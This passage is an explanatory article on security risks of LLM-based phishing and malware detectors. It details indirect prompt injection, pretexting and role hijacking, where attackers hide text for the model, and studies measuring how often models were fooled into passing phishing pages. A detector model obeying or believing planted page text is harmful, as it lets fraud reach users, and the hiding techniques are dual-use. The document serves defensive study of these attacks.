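# Security risks created by using large pretrained models to detect phishing, malware and other attacks

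## How language models came to judge web pages, email and malware

Phishing is a form of fraud in which an attacker imitates a trusted organisation to obtain passwords, card numbers or money. Malware is software designed to damage, spy on or take over someone else's computer. Large organisations receive more of both than their staff could inspect, so software makes the first and often the only judgement. Since 2023, more and more of this software has contained a large language model (LLM). An LLM is pretrained on very large amounts of text, and often images, and performs tasks that people describe to it in words.

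LLMs catch some attacks that older methods miss. They also create new risks for the defender, because the attacker writes part of the model's input, the scanned material often leaves the organisation, and the verdict may depend on a provider that the defender does not control.

### What a security classifier does

A security classifier takes an item (a web page, email, file or log) and returns a label, usually "malicious" or "benign". Other software collects the item and acts on the label. The detector is the whole system, including the model and its instructions.

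A false negative is a malicious item that the detector misses, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags as malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Researchers also report recall, the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious.

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless pages far outnumber phishing pages. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a minimal prompt and 250 legitimate but little-visited websites, and the model labeled 1.6% of them phishing. Suppose a company checks a million harmless pages and a thousand phishing pages a day. At that rate, the detector would raise 16,000 false alarms a day, and even if it caught every phishing page, about 94% of its alarms would be wrong.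 Staff would probably make the detector less sensitive or stop reading the alerts, and more phishing pages would then be missed.

### Detection before language models

The oldest browser defence is the blocklist. Someone reports a phishing page, a security company adds its address to a list, and browsers then block it. New pages are not blocked until they are added to the list. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, which leaves little time for a crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) to find it. A site can also show crawlers a harmless page and human visitors the fraudulent one, a trick called cloaking.

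Researchers trained statistical models to catch bad pages that were not on any list. An engineer picks measurable traits, called features, from the page's address and its HTML (the code that defines the page), and the model learns to use them to separate good pages from bad. Address features include its length and the reputation of its domain. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* that these classifiers became more accurate when they combined address and HTML features, but generalised poorly. This is unsurprising, because the attacker writes the HTML and can change it until its features look normal.

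Appearance is harder for attackers to change, because a fake PayPal page has to look like PayPal. Early visual methods compared the colours of a screenshot with those of genuine pages, and later ones used neural networks to find and match the logo. This work led to reference-based detection. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes this method as identifying the brand that a page presents, then comparing that brand's official domain with the page's domain. A page with PayPal's logo at payp0l.com fails the comparison, and the mismatch also serves as an explanation for the user.

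The method can only recognise imitations of brands on its list. Phishpedia and PhishIntention, two leading detectors of this type, used a list of 277 brands. A longer list takes more work to maintain, and the more logos it holds, the more often two of them look alike. A system named DynaPhish extended the list automatically through search engines, but then needed more than five seconds per page.

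### What a language model adds

An LLM's training text contains a lot about companies and their websites, so the model can often supply a brand's official domain without consulting a list. Liu and colleagues built their detector, PhishLLM, on this observation. PhishLLM uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now several generations old, but its design still illustrates well how a detector can use an LLM.

PhishLLM first tries to identify the domain that belongs to the brand on the page. It takes a screenshot and locates the logo, then one program reads any letters in the logo and another writes a caption for it. For T-Mobile's logo, these programs produce the letter "t" and a caption about a white letter on a pink background. GPT-3.5 uses this text to produce the domain t-mobile.com. LLMs sometimes make up plausible answers, so PhishLLM then checks that the domain is live and that Google's image search returns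 a matching logo for it. Without these checks, the precision of brand recognition fell from 1.00 to 0.78.

PhishLLM then checks whether the page requests credentials. The model searches the visible text for words about sensitive data, such as "password", and about submitting it, such as "sign in". PhishIntention tried to recognise login forms by their layout, but the text is better evidence, and an LLM can read it in many languages. If the page does not request credentials, PhishLLM clicks the button most likely to lead to a login form and checks the page that results. For an ordinary website, it raises an alarm when the domain does not match the brand, the page requests credentials and the domain is not a popular one in Google's index.

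On a benchmark of 6,075 phishing sites and as many harmless ones, PhishLLM reached a recall of 0.75 with no false alarms, compared with 0.44 for Phishpedia and 0.34 for PhishIntention. Phishpedia came close, at 0.74, when it used DynaPhish's growing list of brands. Stronger evidence comes from a 30-day test on the open web, which covered 90,000 websites with new or updated security certificates. PhishLLM found 1,340 phishing pages that human experts confirmed, while Phishpedia found 178 and PhishIntention 107. Of PhishLLM's 1,340 pages, 1,105 imitated brands that were not on the older detectors' list. In a separate one-week trial, PhishLLM found 132 phishing pages and PhishIntention with DynaPhish found 72.

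PhishLLM also missed 339 of 2,773 pages from public phishing feeds. Just over half of the missed pages were cryptocurrency frauds, which prompt the visitor to scan a code or connect a digital wallet. They never request a password, so a test for password requests could not catch them.

Other groups kept the brand list and added an LLM. *KnowPhish* (2024) assembles a large brand database automatically and uses an LLM to find the brand in the HTML when a page shows no logo. *PhishAgent* (2024) gives a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, access to stored and online brand information.

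### Where these detectors now run

Email providers adopted LLMs early. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, credits a new LLM with blocking 20% more spam in Gmail. At Microsoft, human graders used to review most of the messages that customers reported as suspicious, and customers often waited hours for an answer. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) reports that a system of LLMs now does much of this grading, alongside older models and human review. It also reports that a related product, the Phishing Triage Agent, identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts and improved the accuracy of verdicts by 77%. It gives no baseline or sample for either figure, and Microsoft sells the product.

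That agent works in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's alerts and respond to attacks. Microsoft has since renamed the agent and begun to extend it from email to cloud and identity alerts. According to its documentation, the agent leaves an incident open for an analyst when it judges the alert malicious, but closes the alert itself when it judges it a false alarm. A false positive therefore takes up some of an analyst's time, but a real attack that the agent mistakes for a false alarm can disappear from the queue.

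The most detailed public test in malware analysis comes from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus engines. In *Reversing at Scale*, Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) took all 9,981 new programs for Apple devices that arrived on one day in October 2025 and gave an LLM a condensed description of each program's code. The LLM flagged 164 programs, and the engines together flagged 67. Thirty of the engines' alarms were false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft later corrected. The LLM also flagged one program that steals data and that no engine detected that day. Eleven engines detected it ten days later.

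The 164 files included adware, game cheats and at least one legitimate component of a programming tool, and the post does not give the number that were truly malicious. A malware analyst at G DATA (2026), a German antivirus company, found frequent mistakes in key points of LLM-written reports even after five rounds of verification. The analyst considered the verdicts the worst part, because the models misjudge the importance of what they find. The analyst also observed that models with access to antivirus results mostly rely on them, but this criticism does not apply to VirusTotal's test, which withheld those results from the model. The criticism about misjudged importance does apply, because the LLM described the legitimate component accurately and still called it malicious. VirusTotal nevertheless aims to use the method on every file it receives, more than two million a day.

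Software packages are another target, since one poisoned package can reach every program that uses it. The monitoring company Datadog checks npm and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages, every ten minutes for updates to packages on its watch list. A cheap model screens each update and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model that can open files to investigate. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's own collection and caught a compromise of the package node-ipc within five minutes. On 690 proposed code changes, the second model cut false positives from 17 to none. An earlier Datadog post gave a false positive rate of 0.03% on a test set of "hundreds" of changes. That rate is hard to reconcile with the size of the test set,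 because a single false alarm among fewer than a thousand changes would exceed 0.1%.

Some systems act on an LLM's verdict without human review. OpenClaw, which makes software for AI agents, has sent add-on packages for those agents to VirusTotal since February 2026. Its marketplace automatically approves packages that the LLM labels benign, adds warnings to those labeled suspicious and blocks those labeled malicious.

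Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that LLM-based sorting of security data flagged a break-in at the company, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work. It then switched to a model on its own machines, and LLM agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

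Two surveys give a rough upper limit on how many organisations use LLMs for security, because they count every kind of AI, including methods much older than LLMs. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of organisations use AI for cybersecurity and 52% use it for phishing detection. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 responses, 79% of security operations centres have AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

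### One login page, step by step

Suppose an employee reports a link to a page with Microsoft's logo, two input boxes and a domain of ten random letters. A detector like the one Koide and colleagues tested would handle it as follows.

1. The detector fetches the page from the attacker's server. The attacker can already interfere here, by sending a harmless page to anything that looks like a crawler.
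2. It renders the page in a real browser, so that scripts run and the page takes the form a visitor would see.
3. It extracts the address, the HTML and a screenshot. The attacker chose or wrote nearly everything in all three.
4. It builds a prompt that joins the defender's instructions to the extracted material. The model receives both as one input, which makes room for prompt injection: text in the scanned content that the model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence.
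5. It sends the prompt to the model. With hosted inference the model runs on a provider's computers, and the detector reaches it through an interface for programs (an API). At this point the page leaves the organisation, along with any personal data in it, and the provider decides whether to process the request at all.
6. It parses the answer, which should be a small structured record with a true-or-false field for phishing and a short rationale.
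7. It blocks the page, warns the user, alerts an analyst or lets the page through.

Sometimes step 6 yields nothing usable, because the provider is down, the model has refused or the record is malformed. The detector can then fail open, letting the item through, or fail closed, holding it for review. Failing closed is acceptable for email, which can wait in quarantine. People browsing the web will not wait long, and Koide and colleagues measured an average of 14.65 seconds per site with GPT-5, including about three seconds for an added defence. Chrome uses a small LLM on the user's device to help identify scam pages, and runs it in the background to avoid interrupting browsing. Datadog has used a compromise in which the cheaper model's verdict stood when the stronger model failed on an oversized package.

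When nobody interferes, the seven steps work well on obvious fakes. Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten famous brands, and all four models they tested identified every one as phishing in repeated trials. An attacker trying to get past such a detector can in principle change anything on the site, but the page must still deceive people and collect their passwords, and the manipulation must not alert them. For example, a large notice addressed to an AI system might sway the model, but it would puzzle the victim.

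Attackers still have plenty of room within these constraints, because a detector reads much that a visitor never notices, such as HTML comments or tiny text in almost the same colour as its background. Koide and colleagues call this gap perceptual asymmetry. With malware, attackers hardly need to worry about the victim noticing, because almost nobody reads the text inside a program before running it.

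## Why a detector can follow instructions written by the attacker

Prompt injection, in which a model treats scanned content as an instruction instead of as evidence, can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. Indirect prompt injection is the form that threatens detectors. A phishing gang usually has no access to a company's detector, but it can write the instruction into its own page, which the detector then fetches and passes to the model.

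*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it. Models that mark exams have the same weakness. In an experiment in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a demand for the top mark raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by as much as 16. The grading prompt had no protection against such demands.

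Some manipulations contain no instructions. In pretexting, for example, a page might include the statement that it is part of a university's security training, and the model may accept this as true. Koide and colleagues class pretexting as a prompt injection technique, but it can work even on a model that never follows instructions in a page.

### Similar attacks that need different defences

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model, for example to get advice that its maker has forbidden. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's, and prompt injection as material from a tool overriding the user's instruction. The user of a detector is the defender, so suspending abusive accounts, which may help against jailbreaks, does nothing about a hostile web page.

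To create an adversarial example, an attacker makes small changes to an input, such as adjusting a few pixels in a logo, until the model's score crosses from "malicious" to "benign". The changes need not mean anything to a reader, and finding them usually takes a copy of the model or many test queries. An injection works through the meaning of its text, and the attacker can write one without knowing the model's internals. Koide and colleagues point out that one short message can work on many sites. The two methods overlap when an attacker uses an automated search to find the wording of an injection.

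Cloaking swaps in a decoy page before the model sees anything, so even a perfect model would call the page harmless. The remedy is to fetch the page the way a victim would, but that doesn't protect against injection, which works only if the detector receives the real page.

According to David C, comparing prompt injection with SQL injection has misled many security professionals. Databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a careless program pastes a visitor's input into these commands, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a search box and make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the database keeps the input separate from the command and never interprets it as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure, because an LLM only predicts the next piece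 of text from all the text so far and does not distinguish commands from data.

### From the attacker's page to the verdict

The case that detectors are vulnerable by design can be set out in four lines.

1. A detector must read content that the attacker controls.
2. The defender's instructions and the attacker's content reach the model as one stream of tokens.
3. The model has no dependable boundary between instructions and evidence in that stream.
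4. Therefore the attacker can influence the verdict.

This argument does not imply that every attack works or that the attacker can choose any verdict. Most of the dispute is about the missing boundary between instructions and data, but a defender might also hope to avoid the problem earlier by controlling what the model reads.

### What the model reads and the visitor overlooks

The attacker controls everything on a phishing site, even its address, but must not alarm the victim. Instructions to the model are easy to hide from the victim because the model reads text that visitors don't notice, a gap called perceptual asymmetry. Koide and colleagues identify six places where an attacker can put text for the model.

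| Place | What a visitor sees | What the detector can pass to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as the page's title and description | The start of the title in the browser tab | The full text |
| Scripts and comments in the code | Nothing | The full text, if the detector uses raw HTML |
| Invisible elements | Nothing, because the page's styling hides them or puts them off-screen | The full text |
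| Faint visible text | Tiny or near-background lettering, or a footer that few people read | Text in the HTML and pixels in the screenshot |
| Images and other embedded media | Small or faint lettering within a picture | Pixels in the screenshot |
| The URL (the page's address) | A string that many people do not check or cannot interpret | The full text |

Each of these places helps an attacker in a different way. Metadata normally summarises a page, so models tend to give it weight. A URL has little room for text, but detectors treat it as an important clue, and an attacker can start the address with reassuring words while the actual domain further along is malicious. In comments and scripts, an attacker can exploit the fact that an LLM is less strict than a browser about where a piece of code ends. Text that only resembles the end of the document can lead the model to read the next lines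 as if the defender had written them.

Koide and colleagues found that text in metadata, code and invisible elements generally worked better than text in the rendered page. They did not test whether people notice the faint text. Visitors don't see HTML comments in normal browsing, but they may notice small print at the foot of a login page.

Attackers can also hide instructions in files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware-analysis tools that extract the text from a program and submit it to an LLM along with the analyst's question. A comment in the code has no effect when the program runs, so the attacker can write anything in it without breaking the malware.

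### Detectors that see less

A defender can limit which parts of a web page reach the model. If the detector discards the HTML and uses only a screenshot, the model doesn't receive instructions hidden in the metadata, code or invisible elements. But the detector also loses evidence, such as a script that sends the visitor's password to an unrelated server.

Koide and colleagues ran a small test of how much protection this gives. They copied two narrow tasks from systems such as PhishLLM: deciding whether a page requests credentials, and naming the brand it displays. The models received screenshots of 40 imitation login pages with faint text added. Every model gave at least one wrong or unusable answer on each task. When asked for the brand, models sometimes named a fictitious organisation from the planted text. A detector that then looks for this organisation's official domain won't find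 one to compare the page with.

The same test suggests that better vision can make a model easier to mislead with planted text. GPT-5 was the hardest of the four models to mislead in the main experiment, where they also received HTML. With screenshots alone, the planted text affected GPT-5's answer about credentials on 8 of the 40 pages and its answer on the brand task on five. Gemma 3, the lightest model, was affected on only one page in each task, probably because it could not read the faint lettering. Defenders want a model that reads small print, because one wrong letter in a logo can expose a fake, but this ability also lets the model read the attacker's text.

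The pattern is plausible but not established, because forty pages is a small sample and the models differ in more than visual ability. Llama 4, which is neither the strongest nor the lightest of the four, had the worst result on the credentials task, failing on 10 pages, but failed on only one page in the brand task.

A detector could ignore the page and judge only facts such as the domain's age. That would keep the attacker's text away from the model, but defenders added an LLM to read unfamiliar pages in many languages, and the detector would lose that ability.

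### One stream of tokens

An LLM splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Chat software inserts special markers to show where each message begins and who supplied it. The usual roles are the system (the model's provider), the application's developer, the user, and tools, which supply outside material such as web pages. The markers are also tokens. They indicate the source of a passage, but they do not prevent the model from following instructions in it, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from running its input as commands.

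Few people dispute that current models read their instructions and the material they inspect as a single stream. A human analyst also reads the manager's instructions and a suspicious email with the same eyes, but an email that orders the analyst to mark it as safe will probably make the analyst more suspicious. A shared channel is harmless if the reader reliably keeps track of who wrote what, so the risk depends on whether models can do this.

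*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text affected how four models internally represented its role more than its label did. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied them to real conversations and moved text written by users into the tool role. If the models kept track of the source, the classifiers should have identified it as tool text. Instead, in all four models, they gave a probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

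This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through software tools) leak a file, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when the model confused it least with user text, and 70% of the time when the model confused it most.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks they met in training. If so, they should be vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks that a model tracking the source of its text would withstand. The researchers tested this with planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. In an agent task on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, ordinary injections almost always failed, except on the smallest open-weight model, where 26% succeeded. The imitation succeeded 56–70% of the time. In a separate chat test, removing the imitation's characteristic style but keeping its argument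 cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

The researchers examined the internals of only four models, ranging from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest current models may be better at identifying where text came from. But the imitation attack also worked on GPT-5, whose internals they could not inspect.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers have tried to train models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. An instruction hierarchy ranks messages by source, with system messages first, followed by developer, user and tool messages. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first such training used artificial conflicts between instructions to teach GPT-3.5 three levels of priority.

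*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule exactly. The model starts with the set of all possible responses and takes the messages in order, from highest rank to lowest. Each message permits some set of responses. If any of these are still allowed, the model keeps only those. If none are, it ignores the message, so a lower-ranked instruction counts only when it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones already accepted.

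The rule does not fit a detector well. Suppose the developer asks for the answer "phishing" or "not phishing", and the page contains an order to answer "not phishing". The order asks for a permitted answer, so it does not conflict with the developer's request, and the rule, read literally, allows the model to obey it. If the developer instead asks for the correct answer, the order does conflict with the request on a phishing page, but the model has to judge the page before it can notice the conflict, and the attacker is trying to corrupt that judgement. The developer can avoid this problem by forbidding the model to obey anything in the page, which is part of prompt hardening. This still does not stop pretexting, because a false claim contains no order for the model to rank.

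The ranking also relies on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software puts text under a privileged label, the model's training gives that text more influence. A detector that pastes a page into the same message as its question gives the attacker's words the same rank as the defender's. Koide and colleagues' defensive prompt puts the page in the user's message, but a warning about it in the higher-ranking system message.

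Within these limits, the training works. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that repeatedly wrote conflicting instructions, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A program graded every answer. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, the figure fell to 7.1%.

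A single attempt on the trained model succeeded only 0.4% of the time, but the attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. The same model had a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed collection of injection attacks. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap has more than one cause, but it fits Ye and colleagues' view that fixed tests mostly measure resistance to familiar attacks.

Training on more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more injections. A large collection may contain the same attack many times. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, report that frontier models often violate the ranking. Their remedy strengthens higher-ranked messages and weakens conflicting ones by editing the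 model's internal values as it runs. In controlled tests of conflicting instructions, this raised the rate at which models obeyed the higher-ranked message from under 18% to as much as 92%. The remedy requires access to the model's internals, which customers of hosted inference do not normally have.

### Stronger models

The newest models resist injection much better than those that Koide and colleagues tested. The Decoder reports that every attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks.

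A highly capable model can still follow an attacker's instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also highly capable. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated. The contestants could see the conversation before they planted their text, which real attackers can seldom do.

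A model that resists prompt injection in one setting may not resist it in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, an earlier model, all failed in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when they came directly through the chat, but succeeded more often when they came through tools and external content, which is how a detector receives its material.

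All these tests measured whether an attacker could make an agent do something harmful, such as leak a file. Attacking a detector is easier because the model already has to answer "phishing" or "not phishing", and the attacker only has to change which answer it gives. This requires no forbidden action that could reveal the attack, and a false claim may be enough without any instruction. A score of zero on browser tasks is therefore encouraging for detectors, but a test on phishing pages would be stronger evidence.

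An attacker can copy an injection that works, so a low average success rate can understate the risk. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models. If injection defeated a detector on 2% of phishing pages, it would cause fewer misses than ordinary error does in a system like PhishLLM, which missed about 12% of the pages from public phishing feeds with no injection. But that 2% average could include one message that works nearly every time, and attackers would soon put that message on all their pages.

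David C recommends that defenders treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. One remedy is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content. For instance, an assistant should lose access to sensitive tools while it reads a stranger's email. This works less well for a detector, because strangers write nearly everything it reads and the privilege they want to exploit is its power to give a verdict.

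### A page that teaches about injection

Some harmless pages are full of attack text. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many injections that the team found on real websites. It opens with a notice that includes the sentence "Treat the content on this page as educational" and tells AI agents not to follow the quoted commands or read the text in the article's images.

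Suppose someone asks a detector whether this article is malicious. The commands in it are phrased as instructions, but the article quotes them without issuing them, so they are evidence that it discusses attacks. If the model obeyed one, that would be prompt injection even though nobody had attacked the detector, because the term describes what the model does with the text, whatever the writer intended.

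A detector can also make the opposite mistake and call a page malicious just because it contains attack phrases, so it should consider their context. A command is more likely to be an attack if it is hidden in a login page than if it appears in a readable paragraph that explains it. Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack, since some site owners hide messages for AI systems only to stop them from copying the site's content.

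The notice is the harder part because it is addressed to the model and is true. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) separates the question of which source has the authority to direct an action from the question of which text changes the response. The notice may properly change the response as evidence, but it has no authority over the detector, even if its authors are honest.

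Models do not yet reliably distinguish, for example, a command that is quoted from one that is issued. Reynolds wrote pairs of prompts that differ in features like this, and the models in a pilot handled both prompts in a pair correctly in 12 of 24 cases. The pilot had only 18 prompts, and Reynolds presents it as a trial of the method, not a measurement of the models.

A detector should therefore treat the whole article as evidence, including the sentences addressed to the detector. A scammer can copy Unit 42's notice word for word, and a detector that follows the notice in Unit 42's article would also treat the scam page as educational and not read the text in its images.

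## How false claims of legitimacy change a phishing verdict

A phishing page can mislead a detector without ordering it to return a particular verdict. In pretexting, the page falsely claims to be legitimate, for instance to be part of a university's security training. In role hijacking, the page tells the model to answer in a role that makes it judge less strictly. The role might be a person in a hurry, someone elated by winning a prize or an AI that performs poorly.

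Koide and colleagues found pretexting the most effective of the five techniques they tried on phishing pages. It is also the hardest to forbid.

### Why a detector takes false claims into account

A rule against obeying anything in the page would stop role hijacking if the model followed it perfectly, but not pretexting. A pretext is a statement about the page rather than an instruction, and a detector is supposed to weigh what the page contains. The logo, the company address in the footer and the label on the password box are also claims by the page's author, and LLMs recognise unfamiliar phishing largely because they can use this kind of context.

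Some unusual explanations for suspicious pages are true. Companies send their employees imitation phishing pages as an exercise, and web developers put half-finished login pages on temporary domains. A detector that ignored every explanation would flag more of these pages as phishing.

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a claim should count. It depends on how much more often the claim appears on harmless pages than on phishing pages:

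odds that the page is harmless, after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of harmless pages with the claim ÷ share of phishing pages with the claim)

Suppose that among pages that imitate Microsoft's login on an unrelated domain, one in a hundred is a genuine phishing exercise. If half of the exercises carry a notice saying so and only one in a thousand phishing pages does, a page with the notice has about an 83% chance of being harmless, and a detector should give the notice weight. If half of the phishing pages carry it too, that chance falls back to 1%. Phishing gangs can easily copy the notice, so it stops being useful evidence once they learn that detectors rely on it.

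A detector can check some claims, such as a page's claim to be PayPal, against the page's domain. It is harder to check a claim that the page is part of a university's phishing training, because the HTML and screenshot of a training page can be identical to those of a fraudulent one. The university's own domain would support the claim. If the domain is a string of random letters, it gives the claim no support, and a careful analyst would ignore the claim or call the university.

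### Two thousand phishing pages

In an early test, *KnowPhish* inserted a single command into 200 phishing pages and reported "certain robustness". Koide and colleagues tried many more messages, including pretexts.

The researchers made 2,000 test pages by adding each of 25 messages to copies of their ten imitation login pages at each of eight positions, with one message per page. The positions included the page's title, a comment in the code and tiny text in the footer. Five messages were pretexts that presented the page as university research, a training site, a security company's demonstration, an authorised attack exercise or a web developer's test. Eight were role instructions. The other twelve were meant to provoke a refusal, break the format of the model's answer or overload the model.

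The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each model received the page's HTML, a screenshot and an address made of random letters. The minimal prompt contained only the question of whether the page was phishing, and the detailed prompt added instructions for inspecting the domain, appearance and HTML. All four models had recognised the unaltered pages as phishing with either prompt, so the messages account for nearly all the later failures.

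The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pages for which the model failed to answer that the page was phishing:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ true]

N is the number of pages, and yᵢ is the model's answer for page i, which is true (phishing), false (not phishing) or null (missing or invalid). The bracketed term is 1 when yᵢ is false or null, and 0 when it is true.

This formula counts a refusal as a success for the attacker. That makes sense for an automated detector, which needs a usable answer. But an answer of "not phishing" lets the page through, while a refusal does so only if the detector is set to allow pages when it gets no verdict. The formula also counts garbled answers as successes. When one message told GPT-5 to answer as a police dog, the model described the signs of phishing correctly but put a bark where the software expected true or false. The attack success rate is therefore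 higher than the share of phishing pages that a model called harmless.

With the minimal prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 39.9% for GPT-5 to 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Koide and colleagues highlight pretexting's success rate on two models, 58.3% on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast, and both are above the model's average across all techniques. Pretexts made up 400 of the 2,000 pages, so the other techniques together must have succeeded on about 35% of their pages with GPT-5 and 57% with Grok 4 Fast. These figures understate the importance of pretexting, because it normally works by producing a false "not phishing" verdict, which lets the page through even when a detector fails closed.

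The choice of brand made little difference. Success rates for the ten brands usually lay within 11 to 17 percentage points of each other for a given model and prompt.

The detailed prompt cut the rate sharply for GPT-5, to 10.1%, and by about nine percentage points each for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3. However, it raised the rate for Grok 4 Fast from 65.1% to 76.2%. Koide and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions may confuse some models.

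GPT-5 wrongly judged one phishing page to be legitimate after inserted text presented it as a university research site. GPT-5 repeated this claim in its explanation and treated the page's address, which had no connection to the brand it imitated, as a harmless dummy. An unrelated domain is normally the best evidence of phishing, but the false research claim offered an innocent explanation for it. GPT-5 also cited the page's harmless local links and scripts.

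That last observation was correct. Koide and colleagues had given their pages dummy links and scripts, and the pages did belong to a research project. The false claim was therefore partly true, and the code was consistent with it in a way that a working phishing page's code might not be, which made the attacker's task easier. Other choices made the task harder, because the models knew the ten famous brands well and a domain of random letters looks suspicious.

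### Addresses, narrower tasks and real phishing sites

In one of three further experiments, the researchers left the HTML unchanged and put a message only in the page's address. They used five short messages, three of them pretexts about research, security education or development. They tried each message in four parts of the address for each of the ten brands, which gave 200 samples.

Another experiment used 25 real phishing sites that urlscan.io, a service that scans web pages, had labeled malicious on a single day. All four models identified every site as phishing before the researchers added any text. The researchers then inserted pretexts, role instructions and overload messages at three positions each, which made 225 pages.

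| Test | Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 constructed pages | Minimal | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| 2,000 constructed pages | Detailed | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| 200 addresses | Minimal | 20.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| 200 addresses | Detailed | 1.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| 225 pages from real sites | Minimal | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
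| 225 pages from real sites | Detailed | 20.9% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 failed on about half of the pages from real sites with the minimal prompt, which is strong evidence that the attack does not depend on artificial pages. This does not mean that real pages are more vulnerable than constructed ones, because pretexts made up a third of the messages on the real sites and only a fifth on the constructed pages. The percentages are also less certain than the number of pages suggests, because the 225 pages come from only 25 sites, all of them easy for the models.

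The table also shows that the detailed prompt made Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable on the constructed pages but much less vulnerable in the other two tests. Developers could not have predicted this from the prompt, so they should test each new prompt on every model and type of content they use.

The remaining experiment was a small screenshot test of two narrower tasks, recognising a request for credentials and naming the brand. Its four faint messages were two pretexts about security training, a role instruction and an instruction to use another language. Grok 4 Fast failed on three of the 40 pages in the credentials task and two in the brand task, fewer than GPT-5 in both. The training pretexts sometimes led models to answer that a page did not request credentials, even though whether a page asks for a password doesn't depend on who runs it. Breaking phishing detection into simple factual questions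 therefore doesn't stop a pretext from affecting the answers.

All of these experiments used fixed messages. Koide and colleagues did not rewrite a message after it failed or combine several messages in a longer attack, as a determined attacker might. They also used models from 2025, and newer models are probably harder to mislead.

### Changing the page without addressing the model

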